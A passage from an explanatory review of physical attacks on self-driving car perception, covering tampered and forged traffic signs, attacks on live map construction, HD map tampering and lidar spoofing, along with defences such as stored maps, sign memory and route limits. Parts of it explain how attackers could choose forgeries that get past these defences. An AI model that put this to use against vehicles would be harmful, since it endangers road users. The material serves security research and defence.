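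Keen proposed that a car ignore any lane leading into oncoming traffic. This addresses a different weakness from phantom detection, which would have no basis for rejecting the stickers because they were physical marks on a real road. Keen did not present a tested version of the function, which would need to get the direction of traffic from a stored map, oncoming cars or other markings. If it relied on the same lane-detection network that misread the stickers, both could fail together.

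Some researchers who attack perception propose fixes outside it. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) finds common defences for image classifiers ineffective against a fluorescent patch on traffic signs. It suggests HD maps as a defence, because signs rarely move and changes to them generally require official approval. Mobileye gave a similar answer to the researchers who taped the speed-limit sign.

### Three questions that divide the two sides

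Carmakers and security researchers mostly agree that attacks can fool a camera and that a fooled camera need not cause a crash. They disagree about what a buffer must do before anyone can count on it:

1. **Does the buffer use independent information?** The companies point to the number of sensors, maps and people involved. The researchers want to know whether one deception can mislead several of them.
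2. **Does it act in time?** Tesla relies on the driver's ability to take over at any moment. The researchers point to phantoms that last half a second and to drivers who are not watching.
3. **Does it work against a deliberate opponent?** A good record in ordinary traffic shows how the buffer handles accidental faults. The researchers ask for tests in which someone who knows about the buffer tries to defeat it.

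A buffer can have independent information about an attack but too little time to use it, as may happen when an attentive driver encounters a projected lane.

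## Whether a stored map can overrule a false sign or lane

An attacker who tapes over a speed limit sign does not change the map that a company stored in the car months earlier. The car can also look up the limit before the sign comes into view. But the software must know where the car is to use the map, and it needs a rule for when the map and the camera disagree. Companies have published far more about their maps than about such rules.

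### How a car compares the road with its map

To prepare a new area, staff at Waymo (2020) drive sensor-equipped cars down each street while lidar records its shape in three dimensions. The company then adds speed limits, lane lines, stop signs, crosswalks and the positions of traffic lights, and tests the map before sending it to the fleet. A car with a map of this kind typically uses it in five steps:

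1. **Rough position.** Satellite positioning and motion sensors place the car to within a few metres, or worse in tunnels and between tall buildings.
2. **Exact position.** Software shifts and rotates the live lidar measurements until they line up as closely as possible with the walls, kerbs and poles in the stored map. This process, scan matching, gives the car's position and heading.
3. **Lookup.** The software retrieves the signs, signals and lanes that lie ahead, along with the lanes and directions of travel to which each sign applies.
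4. **Matching.** It calculates where each stored sign should appear in the camera image and looks for a detection there. The search area has to be generous, because a heading error of one degree moves the expected place of a sign 50 metres ahead by almost 90 centimetres.
5. **Resolution.** If the map and the detections differ, a rule determines which value reaches the planner.

Scan matching gives the map some protection. Waymo explained in *Building maps for self driving car* (2016) that its cars do not have to rely on GPS or on a single type of data such as lane markings. False paint on the road would therefore have little effect on where such a car places itself.

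Each type of attack on signs produces a different mismatch at the fourth step. After a hiding attack, the map contains a sign that the camera does not detect. After an appearing attack, the camera detects a sign that is missing from the map. After an alteration attack, both have a sign in the same place but with different content. In *Many different approaches to Robocar Mapping*, Brad Templeton points out that the car's software can easily detect a mismatch with a sufficiently detailed map. But innocent events cause the same mismatches. A parked lorry can block a sign, and a city can put up a new sign or change the number on an existing one.

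### Which source wins

Waymo's cars compare live sensor data with the map. When they detect a change in the road, they can reroute and automatically share the change with the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. Waymo does not say what a car immediately does when the two conflict, for example when its map has a limit of 35 mph and its camera reads 85.

Waymo's examples suggest that its cars get the traffic rules from the map and use their sensors to detect what is happening on the road. In one, the map shows that a street is one-way, and the car adjusts its speed and path when it detects a vehicle coming the wrong way. In another, the map shows that a crossing car has a stop sign, but the Waymo vehicle responds if that car is going too fast to stop. Neither example involves a sign that contradicts the map.

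Speed-assist systems are a clearer case because European law covers them. They determine the speed limit, display it, and either warn a speeding driver or hold the car's speed down. The European Union has required them in all new cars since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the technical requirements. According to its preamble, real numerical speed limit signs "should always take precedence" over any other information in the vehicle.

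That principle makes sense for real signs, but the software has only the camera's reading. If a carmaker turned the principle into a simple rule, a correct map would not protect the car from the taped sign McAfee's researchers used, because the reading of 85 would replace the stored 35.

The approval tests would not expose this weakness. A system must determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance driven, and at least 80% on each type of road. Mobileye (2022) puts the length of the test drive at 400 kilometres, so a system could get the limit wrong for 40 of them and still pass. The requirements also exclude signs with significant damage, including vandalism. The European Commission foresaw "manipulated" signs and answered that the driver always remains responsible for obeying the traffic rules.

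The harm from a false high limit is usually small in these systems. Speed control holds the car at or below the limit it has determined, so a false reading of 85 raises that cap but does not itself make the car accelerate. The risk grows when other functions use the same value. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework*, an industry guideline by van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard (2025), notes that speed assistance can also support adaptive cruise control. A false low limit can affect the car's speed more directly, since the EU regulation allows a car on cruise control to slow down automatically instead of sounding a warning.

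Owners' manuals show that carmakers combine map data and camera readings in different ways. According to Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, the car reads the stored limit only if the camera does not recognise a speed limit sign. This helps if an attacker hides a sign, but not if the attacker alters one and the camera still recognises it. Nissan's 2025 Juke manual describes the displayed limit as a combination of map data and camera recognition, but does not explain how the car combines them. In BMW's *Driver assistance systems*, the car compares signs that carry extra symbols with its onboard data, then displays or ignores them "depending on the situation". Neither the Nissan nor the BMW description is detailed enough for an owner to work out what the car would do with a forged sign.

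In its 2020 reply to McAfee, Mobileye cited maps as a safeguard for self-driving cars. It also offers them for speed assistance, where the stored map can provide the limit when a sign is out of view, behind a tree or worn by weather. The company calls this vision backed by crowdsourced "memory". This resembles Mazda's rule, but Mobileye does not explain what happens when a clearly visible sign contradicts the map.

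A year later, Mobileye (2023) announced a speed-assist system that uses only cameras and no map, approved in all 27 EU countries as well as Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. Carmakers can use it to meet the EU standard without buying map or GPS data from another company. Where signs are missing, the software infers the limit from the type of road in the camera image.

Mobileye reports that this feature works better than map-based systems. That may be true in ordinary traffic, where maps are often out of date, but it is little evidence of how the feature handles forged signs. In principle, software that recognises a residential street could reject a limit of 85 there. But Mobileye presents the feature as a way to fill gaps, and it depends on the same cameras that misread the sign.

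### Weighing the map against the camera

A car does not have to choose one source and ignore the other. It can treat the map as a starting estimate and the camera's reading as evidence, then combine them with Bayes' rule:

P(limit | reading) ∝ P(limit) × P(reading | limit)

P(limit) is the map prior, the probability of each speed limit before the camera reads the sign. P(reading | limit) is how likely the camera is to give that reading if that limit is the true one. The software multiplies the two for each possible limit, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

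To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the map gives a 99% probability that the limit is still 35 mph, 1% that roadworks have temporarily reduced it to 25, and 0.01% that it is now 85. Suppose also that the camera is 1,000 times more likely to read a given number when it is the true limit than when it is not.

| Speed limit | Map only | After the camera reads 85 | After the camera reads 25 |
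|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mph | 99% | 90% | 9% |
| 25 mph | 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 85 mph | 0.01% | 9% | Almost 0% |

If the camera reads 85, that limit's weight of 0.0001 is multiplied by 1,000. This gives 0.1 against about 1 for the other two limits together, or a probability of about 9%. The same calculation for a reading of 25 gives 10 against about 1, or 91%. The camera evidence is equally strong in both cases. The map overrules the reading of 85 because that limit is implausible on this road, but not the reading of 25, because roadworks are common enough to explain it.

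An attacker can exploit this by choosing a plausible speed limit. If the map data implies a 0.1% chance that the city has raised the limit to 45, a camera reading of 45 lifts that probability to about 50%. Even a correctly working map contains no information that would distinguish a forged 45 from a real one.

The 1,000 to 1 ratio is also misleading during an attack, because it describes how the camera performs on ordinary signs. If tape makes a 35 mph sign read as 85 as reliably as a real 85 mph sign would, the ratio is 1 to 1 and the reading should not change the software's estimate of the speed limit. But software that does not detect the tampering will still apply the 1,000 to 1 ratio.

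Repeated readings can make this worse. A camera photographs the same sign many times as the car approaches. If the software treats just two of those images as independent evidence, the ratio becomes a million to one, and the probability of 85 rises from 9% to 99%. Images of one altered sign all show the same alteration, so the software should count them as little more than one piece of evidence.

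Designers also have to consider the harm each mistake could do. Driving at 25 in a 35 zone usually adds a few seconds to the trip, while driving at 35 past workers in the road could kill someone. A cautious designer might therefore make the car slow down even if there were only a 20% chance that the limit was 25, but let it speed up only when it was nearly certain of the higher limit. Under that policy, a map gives good protection against forgeries that raise the limit but very little against forgeries that lower it.

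### What the stored map covers

A map is most useful for things that stay in one place for years. It helps much less when the false perception is of something temporary or moving.

| False perception | What a stored map contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altered or hidden permanent sign | The sign's position and content | Whether the city has changed the sign |
| False stop sign on an open road | No stop sign at that place | Whether the stop sign is new or temporary |
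| False lane line | Lane positions and direction of traffic | Whether roadworks have moved the lanes |
| Wrong colour at a traffic light | The position of the signal | Which colour is lit |
| Forged temporary sign | Nothing, unless someone has reported roadworks | Almost everything |
| Phantom or hidden pedestrian or vehicle | The road layout around it | Whether anyone is there |

Keen's proposed check on lanes requires the direction of traffic, which a stored map could supply. To use the map, the car would need to determine its position to well within a lane's width, and ordinary satellite navigation often cannot provide that accuracy.

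The case for trusting the map is also strong when a stop sign is hidden. If the map contains a stop sign that the camera does not detect, the car can stop anyway, and if the city has removed the sign, the car only makes a needless stop. A false stop sign is harder to dismiss, because crews put up temporary ones when signals fail. A driver who ignores a real one may hit crossing traffic, so stopping is again the safer choice.

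### When the road changes

A car that always trusted its stored map over the signs it detects would resist forged signs, but it would also follow outdated map entries. Suppose that 1% of signs change each year and that the car receives one map update a year, the minimum frequency in the EU regulation. On average, 0.5% of its stored signs would be wrong. If the car passed 200 signs a day, it would follow an average of one outdated entry a day, while its driver might never encounter a forged sign. More frequent updates would reduce these errors, but they can't cover a sign that a crew put up this morning.

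Some of those errors would be dangerous. The car would drive through a new stop sign or keep to the old speed limit outside a new school. At roadworks, it might follow the stored lane towards the workers in it. Waymo trains its vehicles to respond to handheld signs, to drive around cones of many colours and sizes, and to change lanes for roadworks even when the proper signs are missing (Waymo, 2023). A car could not do these things if its map always overruled what its sensors detected.

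Nissan also warns drivers that its system may show the wrong speed limit because of outdated navigation data, changes in road routing or signs at construction sites. Its list of causes includes speed stickers on buses and trucks, which resemble the phantom sign that the Ben-Gurion researchers hid in an advertisement but appear in ordinary traffic. A map could help the system reject such a sticker, but only if the map's data for that road were current.

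If the road ahead does not match the map, a driverless car can take another street without deciding whether its map or its sensors are right. This is sensible for a single vehicle, but someone who fakes a road closure could divert traffic without causing any dangerous movement. Sharing the change with the fleet could spread the diversion to cars that have not yet reached the place. Waymo's mapping team checks some changes before they reach other cars, which should limit such mistakes, but the company does not say which ones it checks.

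### Maps that passing cars keep up to date

Surveying every street with special vehicles is expensive, which is one reason for crowdsourced maps such as Mobileye's Road Experience Management. Data from millions of vehicles keeps the map current, but cars that pass an altered speed-limit sign may also add the false limit to it.

How easily a false speed limit enters the map depends on how many reports the company requires. Suppose a server changes a limit once 50 cars have reported the new one, and an altered sign fools every car. On a road that 1,000 participating cars use each day, the false limit would enter the map in a little over an hour. On a road with ten such cars a day, it would take five days. Real changes would also reach the map sooner on the busier road.

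A false speed limit would spread more slowly if the forged sign worked only from certain distances or in certain light, because some cars would still report the correct limit. Disagreement between cars could also reveal the attack. If some cars report a sudden jump from 35 to 85 and others contradict them, that is a good reason for a person to look at the pictures before anyone changes the map.

An attacker might also send reports from cars that don't exist. Deng and colleagues describe Sybil attacks, in which many fake drivers send false positions to a map server, for example to simulate a traffic jam. The server therefore has to check both that reports come from real vehicles and that those vehicles agree.

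### Maps built live from the cameras

Many developers now want the car to draw its own map while it drives, a technique called online map construction. A neural network takes images from cameras all around the vehicle and produces an overhead map of the nearby road, with road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* that the technique is widely adopted, and they name Mobileye and the Chinese carmakers XPeng and Li Auto among the companies that use it.

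A live map cannot go out of date, and it works on roads that nobody has surveyed. But like the map in Tesla's 2018 software, it offers almost no independent check on the cameras. The network draws what is visible now, so the map cannot show that a lane line was absent yesterday. It also typically leaves out speed limits, so the car could not use it to check an altered speed-limit sign.

Lou and colleagues found that these networks tend to draw roads as symmetrical. Where one edge of the road turns off and the other continues straight, the network may draw both as straight, leaving the turning off the map. The researchers tested two published networks, MapTR and VectorMapNet, on 100 such scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Without any attack, MapTR drew the road as symmetrical in about a third of the scenes, and VectorMapNet did so in 60.

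The researchers traced the bias partly to the training data, where only about a fifth of scenes were asymmetrical. MapTR's confidence was also higher when it wrongly drew a symmetrical road than when it drew an asymmetrical one. A planner that relied on that confidence would therefore get little warning of the error.

Their attack used either a bright light or a printed board at the roadside to trigger the bias. In the nuScenes scenes, a standard planner used MapTR's map to choose a path:

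| Result in 100 asymmetrical scenes | No attack | Random placement or simple search | Optimised light | Optimised board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner could not reach at least one destination | 27% | 33–37% | 44% | 44% |
| A planned path crossed the real edge of the road | 10% | 11–22% | 27% | 21% |

A light at randomly chosen positions raised the share of unsafe paths from 10% to 22%, and the optimised attack added only five more points. Careful design mattered more for the printed board, since the random version barely changed the result. Adding lidar to the map-building network reduced the effect of the attacks but did not eliminate it.

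Lou and colleagues also drove their own test car on closed roads in an industrial park to test the attack at eight places with asymmetrical layouts. Without interference, MapTR drew seven of the eight turnings correctly. It missed all eight with the light and seven with the board. Attempts to make the road appear to turn too early succeeded at only three places with the light and two with the board.

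The team recorded camera images at each place and ran the network on them to measure the resulting map. No car steered towards a kerb because of a false map, and the team did not test a commercial vehicle. The effect weakened once the car had passed the light or board, so later images could correct the map. Extra training on asymmetrical roads reduced the share of unreachable destinations by up to 11%, but unsafe paths by only 3%.

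In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary-looking changes that could mislead MapTR. Their method, MIRAGE, uses an image generator to make slight changes to real images from nuScenes. It keeps the road layout but varies features such as shadows and wet patches, searching for a version that corrupts MapTR's map.

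Attacks that used MIRAGE to hide road edges cut the average number that MapTR detected by 57.7%, from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene. A planner that used the resulting maps left the road in 52% of scenes and stopped or swerved needlessly in 33%. Attacks that used MIRAGE to create false edges added an average of 1.88 per scene, while two older attack methods added none.

The study reports that hiding edges corrupted 96% of planned paths, but this counts every path that scored even slightly worse by the planner's own measure, so it includes small detours as well as drives into a field. The 52% figure is more informative, but it should not be attributed to the attack alone, because the planner also left the road in up to 28% of cases in a selection of especially difficult images without any attack.

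The changes were hard to filter out. A standard image filter restored about 81% of the road edges that ordinary pixel noise had hidden, but only 36% of those that MIRAGE had hidden. Such filters remove fine, unnatural patterns, but shadows are broad and look natural. A more elaborate method removed about 78% of the false edges but was much less effective at restoring the hidden ones. The researchers suggest also checking whether a shadow fits the sun's position, for example, or whether lidar and radar agree with the cameras.

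MIRAGE's physical test was much smaller. The researchers drew rough chalk versions of two patterns on an empty private road, drove over it in a Tesla Model 3 with a separate camera on the roof, and ran MapTR on the footage. They did not test Tesla's own software. In the hiding test, the lane divider vanished from MapTR's map but both road edges remained. In the other test, MapTR added a pedestrian crossing that did not exist and a fragment of a false road edge. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and a test on one road is too small to estimate how often the attack would work.

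In the main experiments of both studies, the planner used the live map without comparing it with a stored one. The results therefore show what can go wrong when a live map replaces a stored map, but not how well a car with both would resist such attacks.

Combining them would not be simple. On 6,008 ordinary nuScenes samples, Wang, Song and colleagues found that MapTR missed at least one road edge or lane divider in 97.5%. Most of these errors were minor, but a car that raised an alarm at every difference from its stored map would do so almost constantly. Engineers would have to make the car ignore small differences, and an attacker could try to stay within that limit.

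### The right map in the wrong place

A car can retrieve the wrong entry from an accurate map if it misjudges its own position. An error of three metres can place it in the neighbouring lane, and a slightly larger one can place it on the service road beside the motorway it is actually on. The software would then compare a genuine sign with the entry for another road. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists GPS errors, which can occur without an attack, among the reasons its system can fail.

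Scan matching protects a car from false GPS signals, but false laser returns can mislead it. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents an attack that sends such returns to a car's lidar so that the live measurements line up with the stored map in the wrong position. The paper also introduces a score for how vulnerable scan matching is to this attack, which an attacker could use to choose where to attack and a developer could use to find weak spots.

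To get a forged sign past the map this way, an attacker would have to fool the camera and also shift the car's estimated position to a place where the map agrees with the sign. That is considerably harder than altering the sign alone. But an attacker who can shift the estimated position may not need the sign, since a car whose estimate is off by a lane's width may steer into the next lane.

Changing the map would affect many cars at once. Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks*, simulated map tampering at an intersection in Tokyo using Autoware, an open-source driving system. They widened one lane in the map from 3 metres to 4.5 but left the simulated road unchanged, which shifted the car's path by up to about 1.1 metres. A 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3-metre lane has about 55 centimetres on each side, so a shift of that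 size would take it over the line.

Larger changes did not always make the attack stronger. When the map showed a lane 5 metres wide, the planned path became unrealistic and the car stopped before reaching its destination. But when the researchers added a false centre line, the car followed it closely. They tested the attack only in simulation, and note that on a real road, cameras, lidar and radar might compensate for some false map data.

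Sato and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which let a car check that a map update came from the right company and that nobody changed it on the way. Signatures would stop an outsider from sending cars a false map. But if customers' cars misread an altered sign and reported a false speed limit, the company would sign the resulting update like any other, and cars would accept it.

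## Whether cars that remember signs are harder to fool

A car without a stored map can still compare what its camera detects now with what it detected a few seconds ago. With spatial memorization, a car that recognises a stop sign once from far away remembers it, even if stickers prevent the camera from detecting the sign for the rest of the approach. Wang and colleagues discovered this design while studying why attacks that succeed in the laboratory mostly fail on commercially available cars.

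### Thirty tests on four production models

Academic researchers usually test an attack on a neural network that anyone can download. Wang and colleagues instead tested three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on real cars. They chose these because each had already worked in the physical world against a network other than the one it was designed to fool. That made them the most likely to fool a carmaker's software, which outsiders cannot inspect.

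The team designed each attack against a public network, called the surrogate model, and then tried it on the cars. This is a black-box attack because the attacker never sees the target's software. The team used two surrogates with different architectures. They altered stop signs and 25 mph signs and ran all tests outdoors on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as failed if the car's display showed the correct sign.

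The attacks worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the papers that introduced the attacks was 51.6%. The FTE paper had reported success on a commercial car, but the attack did not work across the models and signs in this study.

The two successes also matter. Wang and colleagues concluded that some commercial systems from leading brands can be more vulnerable to these attacks than academic models. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced the study as a demonstration of how cheap and easy sticker attacks are, although the stickers usually had no effect on these cars.

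The researchers tested only four models, but they estimate that their setup represents at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They did not name the models, so owners cannot tell whether their car is one of the vulnerable ones.

### A stop sign shown for one second

To investigate the failures, the researchers showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it. The car still had the sign in memory 60 seconds later, whereas ordinary tracking would have dropped it within about three seconds.

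The researchers found that the car remembered the sign until it had finished responding to it, for example by driving past the sign's position. This is evidence against a very long timer, which could also have explained the earlier result. They inferred from the car's behaviour that the software stores both the type of sign and its location, but they could not read the code to check.

Remembering signs is useful even when nobody is attacking the car. A lorry may block the camera's view of a stop sign just before the junction, and the car still has to stop.

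### Every moment, or only one

Suppose an attack always fails during the first half of a car's approach and always succeeds during the second. Its success rate across video frames would be 50%. But if the attack hides a real sign, it will never work on a car that remembers signs, because the camera stores the sign during the first half. If the attack creates a false sign, it will always work, because the camera stores it during the second half.

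Wang and colleagues built new measures of success from this difference. A hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the camera could store the sign, while an appearing attack must succeed at only one. If p₁ to pₙ are the chances of success at each moment, and the moments are independent, then:

P(hiding works) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(appearing works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each of ten moments during an approach, a hiding attack works on 0.5¹⁰ of approaches, or about 0.1%, because it must succeed at all ten moments. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so it works on the other 99.9%. To work on half of all approaches, a hiding attack would need a 93% chance at each moment, while an appearing attack would need only 7%.

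How many chances the car has to store a sign depends on its speed. The researchers divide the approach into segments, each the distance the car travels in the minimum time it needs to store a sign. Suppose the camera can read a sign from 40 metres away and the car needs 0.4 seconds to store it. At 10 metres per second (22 mph), each segment is 4 metres long and the car has ten chances. At twice that speed it has five, and the hiding attack's success rate rises from 0.1% to about 3%, so the memory protects least on fast roads.

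Real moments are correlated, because the camera photographs the same sign in the same light throughout the approach. This correlation makes hiding attacks more likely to work and appearing attacks less likely to. If all ten moments succeed or fail together, both attacks work 50% of the time. If the ten behave like two independent moments, hiding attacks work 25% of the time and appearing attacks 75%.

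However, it can't make hiding a sign easier than faking one if both attacks have the same chance of success at each moment. Hiding must succeed at every moment, and an attack that does so has also succeeded at the one moment that faking requires. In practice the chances may differ, since making a network miss a sign and making it detect a false one are different tasks.

### Earlier attacks, recalculated

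When Wang and colleagues applied their measure to earlier white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the target network, average success fell from about 56% to about 7%. For hiding attacks transferred from one network to another, the figure was about 13%. In some calculations, hiding and appearing attacks with similar conventional scores differed by more than 93 percentage points on their measure.

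The new measure also changed which attack designs looked worthwhile. One improvement that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points to the success rate added only about one. This can happen because, under the formula, raising the chance of success at each of ten independent moments from 50% to 70% raises a hiding attack's overall success only from 0.1% to 3%.

These calculations help explain why the attacks failed on real cars, but they don't prove that memory was the cause, because nobody can tell from a correct display whether the stickers ever fooled the camera. Wang and colleagues say memory is one major factor that might explain the gap. The white-box result is better evidence for memory's role, because the attacker already knew the network, so poor transfer between networks can't explain the drop.

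Even there, the researchers who designed the attacks did not know about the memory. An attacker who knew about it could concentrate on making an attack work throughout the car's approach to the sign.

### A night-time attack that persists

Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, tested an attack using altered signs that look almost normal by day but mislead a car's camera at night, when they reflect headlights. Because the car's own headlights trigger the effect, it can last for most of the approach.

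In tests, a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note each approached a Japanese 30 km/h sign 20 times from 50 metres away, at 5 km/h.

| Car | Recognised the normal sign | Recognised the altered sign | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 95% | 40% | 60% |
| Nissan e-Note | 90% | 25% | 75% |

With only 20 runs per car, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81% for the Toyota and 51% to 91% for the Nissan. The results therefore don't show that one car is more vulnerable than the other, though they do show that a hiding attack can often defeat commercial sign recognition. Tsuruoka and colleagues report that no attack on a speed-limit sign succeeded in the earlier tests by Wang and colleagues.

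The team's tests on research models suggest why this attack did better. The team drove towards altered signs with its own camera and measured the attack's success in seven distance bands between 15 and 50 metres. At 5 km/h, an altered stop sign fooled one model in 56% to 99% of frames, depending on the band, averaging 77%. If each band gives the car one independent chance to store the sign, the chance of hiding it in all seven is the product of the rates, which is only 14%. An altered 65 mph sign fooled the same model in at least 96% of frames in every band, and the same calculation gives 94%. A hiding attack that fails in a small share of frames at each distance is therefore much less likely to succeed overall than its average rate suggests.

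A car that detects a stop sign late may still have time to stop. Hard braking from 30 mph takes 11 metres, so a car that detects the sign at 20 metres has about two-thirds of a second to start braking. Tsuruoka and colleagues underrate this when they argue that the stop-sign attack's weakness at close range matters little because a car must decide whether to stop before it gets that close.

The researchers suggest that short-lived memory may explain why the production cars resisted the attack better than the research models did. The memory they describe is closer to ordinary tracking than to the 60-second memory in the earlier experiment. They did not test how long the Toyota or the Nissan keeps a sign in memory.

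The low test speed should also make it harder to hide the sign. At 5 km/h, a car takes 36 seconds to cover 50 metres, so its camera has about ten times as long to recognise the sign as at 50 km/h, though many of the extra images are nearly identical. The attack might therefore work more often at normal speed, but the researchers did not test that on the production systems.

### When the number changes

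The Toyota missed the new sign and kept displaying 50 km/h, since a speed limit applies until the next one replaces it. The Nissan wrongly displayed 60 km/h.

The Nissan's error falls between hiding and appearing, because the attacker has to suppress the correct number and also produce a wrong one. How hard this is depends on how the car handles conflicting readings as it approaches the sign. If it keeps the first number, the attacker only has to fool it from far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, a single reading near the sign can correct an earlier error or replace a correct number with a wrong one.

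In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), a study of an infrared display placed in front of real signs, the misclassification changed with distance. One altered sign was classified as the end of all limits at 20 metres, a ban on vehicles at 15 and 10 metres, and a 70 km/h limit at 5 metres. The classifiers were research models. A production car would need a rule for choosing among such readings, and that rule could determine whether the driver sees a false speed limit or no limit.

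### Forged signs

The asymmetry in the formulas favors attackers who use false signs, but Wang and colleagues measured only hiding attacks on their four cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* provides the clearest later test of an appearing attack on production cars. Its DiffSign pictures fooled production vehicles in 97% of runs.

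In those tests, the researchers placed the pictures straight ahead of the car or to one side and drove past ten times in each setting. One of the two cars could not recognise stop signs, so the researchers mainly used a false 5 km/h speed limit sign, and added a false children-crossing sign for one car. Someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away until its memory had cleared, so a sign stored in one run could not count as a success in the next.

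Memory can't explain all of the gap between 97% here and 6.67% in the hiding tests. DiffSign is a newer attack that transfers unusually well between networks, and its pictures would probably have fooled cars without such a memory too. In outdoor tests on a research model, the false speed-limit sign succeeded in over 96% of frames, both by day and by night.

A car's memory for signs should matter more when an attack works only some of the time. At night, the false stop sign fooled the research model in 47.8% of frames. The researchers argue that the attack would succeed 100% of the time against a commercial system, because the system needs to detect a sign only once to remember it. They tested commercial systems on a sunny afternoon, so they have not confirmed this prediction at night.

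A similar memory could also make brief phantoms more dangerous. The Ben-Gurion researchers stopped a Tesla with a stop sign that appeared for half a second during an advertisement on a screen. A car that stores a sign that quickly could keep responding after the sign disappears. This would explain how such a short image could stop a car, but nobody has shown that the Tesla in that test stored signs this way.

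### Asking for more evidence before storing a sign

Carmakers could require several detections before the car stores a sign. Suppose again that the camera has ten independent chances to detect the sign and that an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding each time.

| Detections required | Hiding attack works | Appearing attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| 5 | 38% | 62% |
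| 8 | 94.5% | 5.5% |

Each requirement added before a car stores a sign makes it harder for an attacker to get a forged sign stored, but easier to hide a real one. The safer choice depends on the sign, as it does when a map and a camera disagree, so a carmaker might let the car store a stop sign on little evidence but require more for a higher speed limit.

A stricter threshold would do little against a DiffSign picture that the camera detects in nearly every frame. The car would have to reject the picture before storing it. The researchers tried three published filters that look for suspicious patches in an image. The most effective filter cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then recognised only 4% of real signs. With another filter, the detector still recognised 97% of real signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time.

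The researchers suggest making detectors rely more on a sign's text. When they removed the word from a generated stop sign, only 19% of people recognised it, but the detector did so 82% of the time. If the software needed readable text, an attacker would have to add it, and people would be more likely to notice the fake. That could help an attentive driver, though a readable forgery might fool the driver as well.

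Many cars may have no stored speed limit to check a forged sign against. Tsuruoka and colleagues cite a survey in which 12 of 13 major carmakers used only cameras for sign recognition. Mazda's and Nissan's manuals describe systems that also use map data, so the count may not hold in every market.

### From the display to the brakes

All the production-car results from Wang's, Tsuruoka's and the DiffSign teams concern what the car displayed, not how it drove. Tsuruoka and colleagues argue that a misread sign immediately affects a car's speed, but they did not measure any change in speed. In McAfee's tape test, a Tesla began to accelerate, which is more direct evidence that a misread sign affects speed.

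One detection may be enough to put a false sign in a car's memory, but it has to come early enough to change what the car does. In the DiffSign researchers' simulation, their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of older attacks never did. One of the older attacks, SIB, worked only from about 15 metres away, which the researchers consider too close to influence the car's decision. At 30 mph, a car that needs 11 metres to stop would then have about 0.3 seconds to confirm the sign and begin braking.

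In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried patches that together could register as a stop sign. Several versions produced a high rate of stop-sign detections without making the vehicle stop. The researchers leave the reason for future work, so it is unclear whether a deliberate safeguard ignored the sign or the detections came at the wrong moments.

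## What restricting where and when a vehicle drives can prevent

Limits on where and when a car drives can prevent some consequences of a false reading, though they don't correct the reading itself, as stored maps and sign memory can. A car that never uses freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, even if it misjudges the cones. An operator can also impose a limit on the day it learns of a problem, long before its engineers have a repair. Waymo imposed such limits several times in 2026, sometimes within hours and sometimes only after many incidents.

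### How operators set and enforce the limits

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), sent to California's public utilities commission, describes the operational design domain (ODD) that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The ODD is very broad, covering freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and hours, in any rain or fog. Apart from its geographic boundary, it only bars driverless cars from operating when there is widespread snow or ice on the road.

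Roadworks and heavy rain were therefore inside the approved ODD. Waymo sets the narrower limits itself, and may restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, near certain road features or in certain weather. You therefore can't tell from the permit alone where the cars will drive on a given day.

A robotaxi operator can enforce its limits at four points:

1. **Booking.** The software refuses a pick-up or drop-off outside the service area.
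2. **Route planning.** The planner searches only the roads that the map marks as permitted. To close a road to the fleet, the operator changes its entry in the map.
3. **Service control.** Staff follow weather forecasts and notices of roadworks, and suspend service or close roads before cars get there.
4. **Monitoring while driving.** The car compares its position with the permitted area, and its surroundings with the permitted conditions. If it finds itself outside either, Waymo's system is designed to be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition.

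The car can detect that it has crossed a boundary using only its estimated position and the stored map. Detecting a change in conditions usually requires it to recognise something with its sensors, and an attacker may be able to interfere with that recognition.

| Limit | What enforces it | What a false scene could do in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the service area | Position and stored boundary | Nothing, unless it also shifts the car's estimated position |
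| Stay off freeways | Position and road type in the map | Nothing, with the same exception |
| Avoid a district at certain hours | Position, map and clock | Nothing, with the same exception |
| Suspend service in severe weather | Forecasts and staff | Nothing |
| Keep out of unannounced roadworks | Sensors that detect cones, signs and workers | Hide a real closure or create a false one |
| Stop for deep water | Sensors that detect the water | Hide a flood or create a false one |

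An operator can sometimes restrict a vehicle by location instead of relying on its perception. If a highway agency announces that a ramp will close at night, the operator can block the ramp in the map, so the car doesn't need to recognise the closure sign. This does not work for a burst water main or a road crew that arrives unannounced.

### The same mistake at 25 and 65 mph

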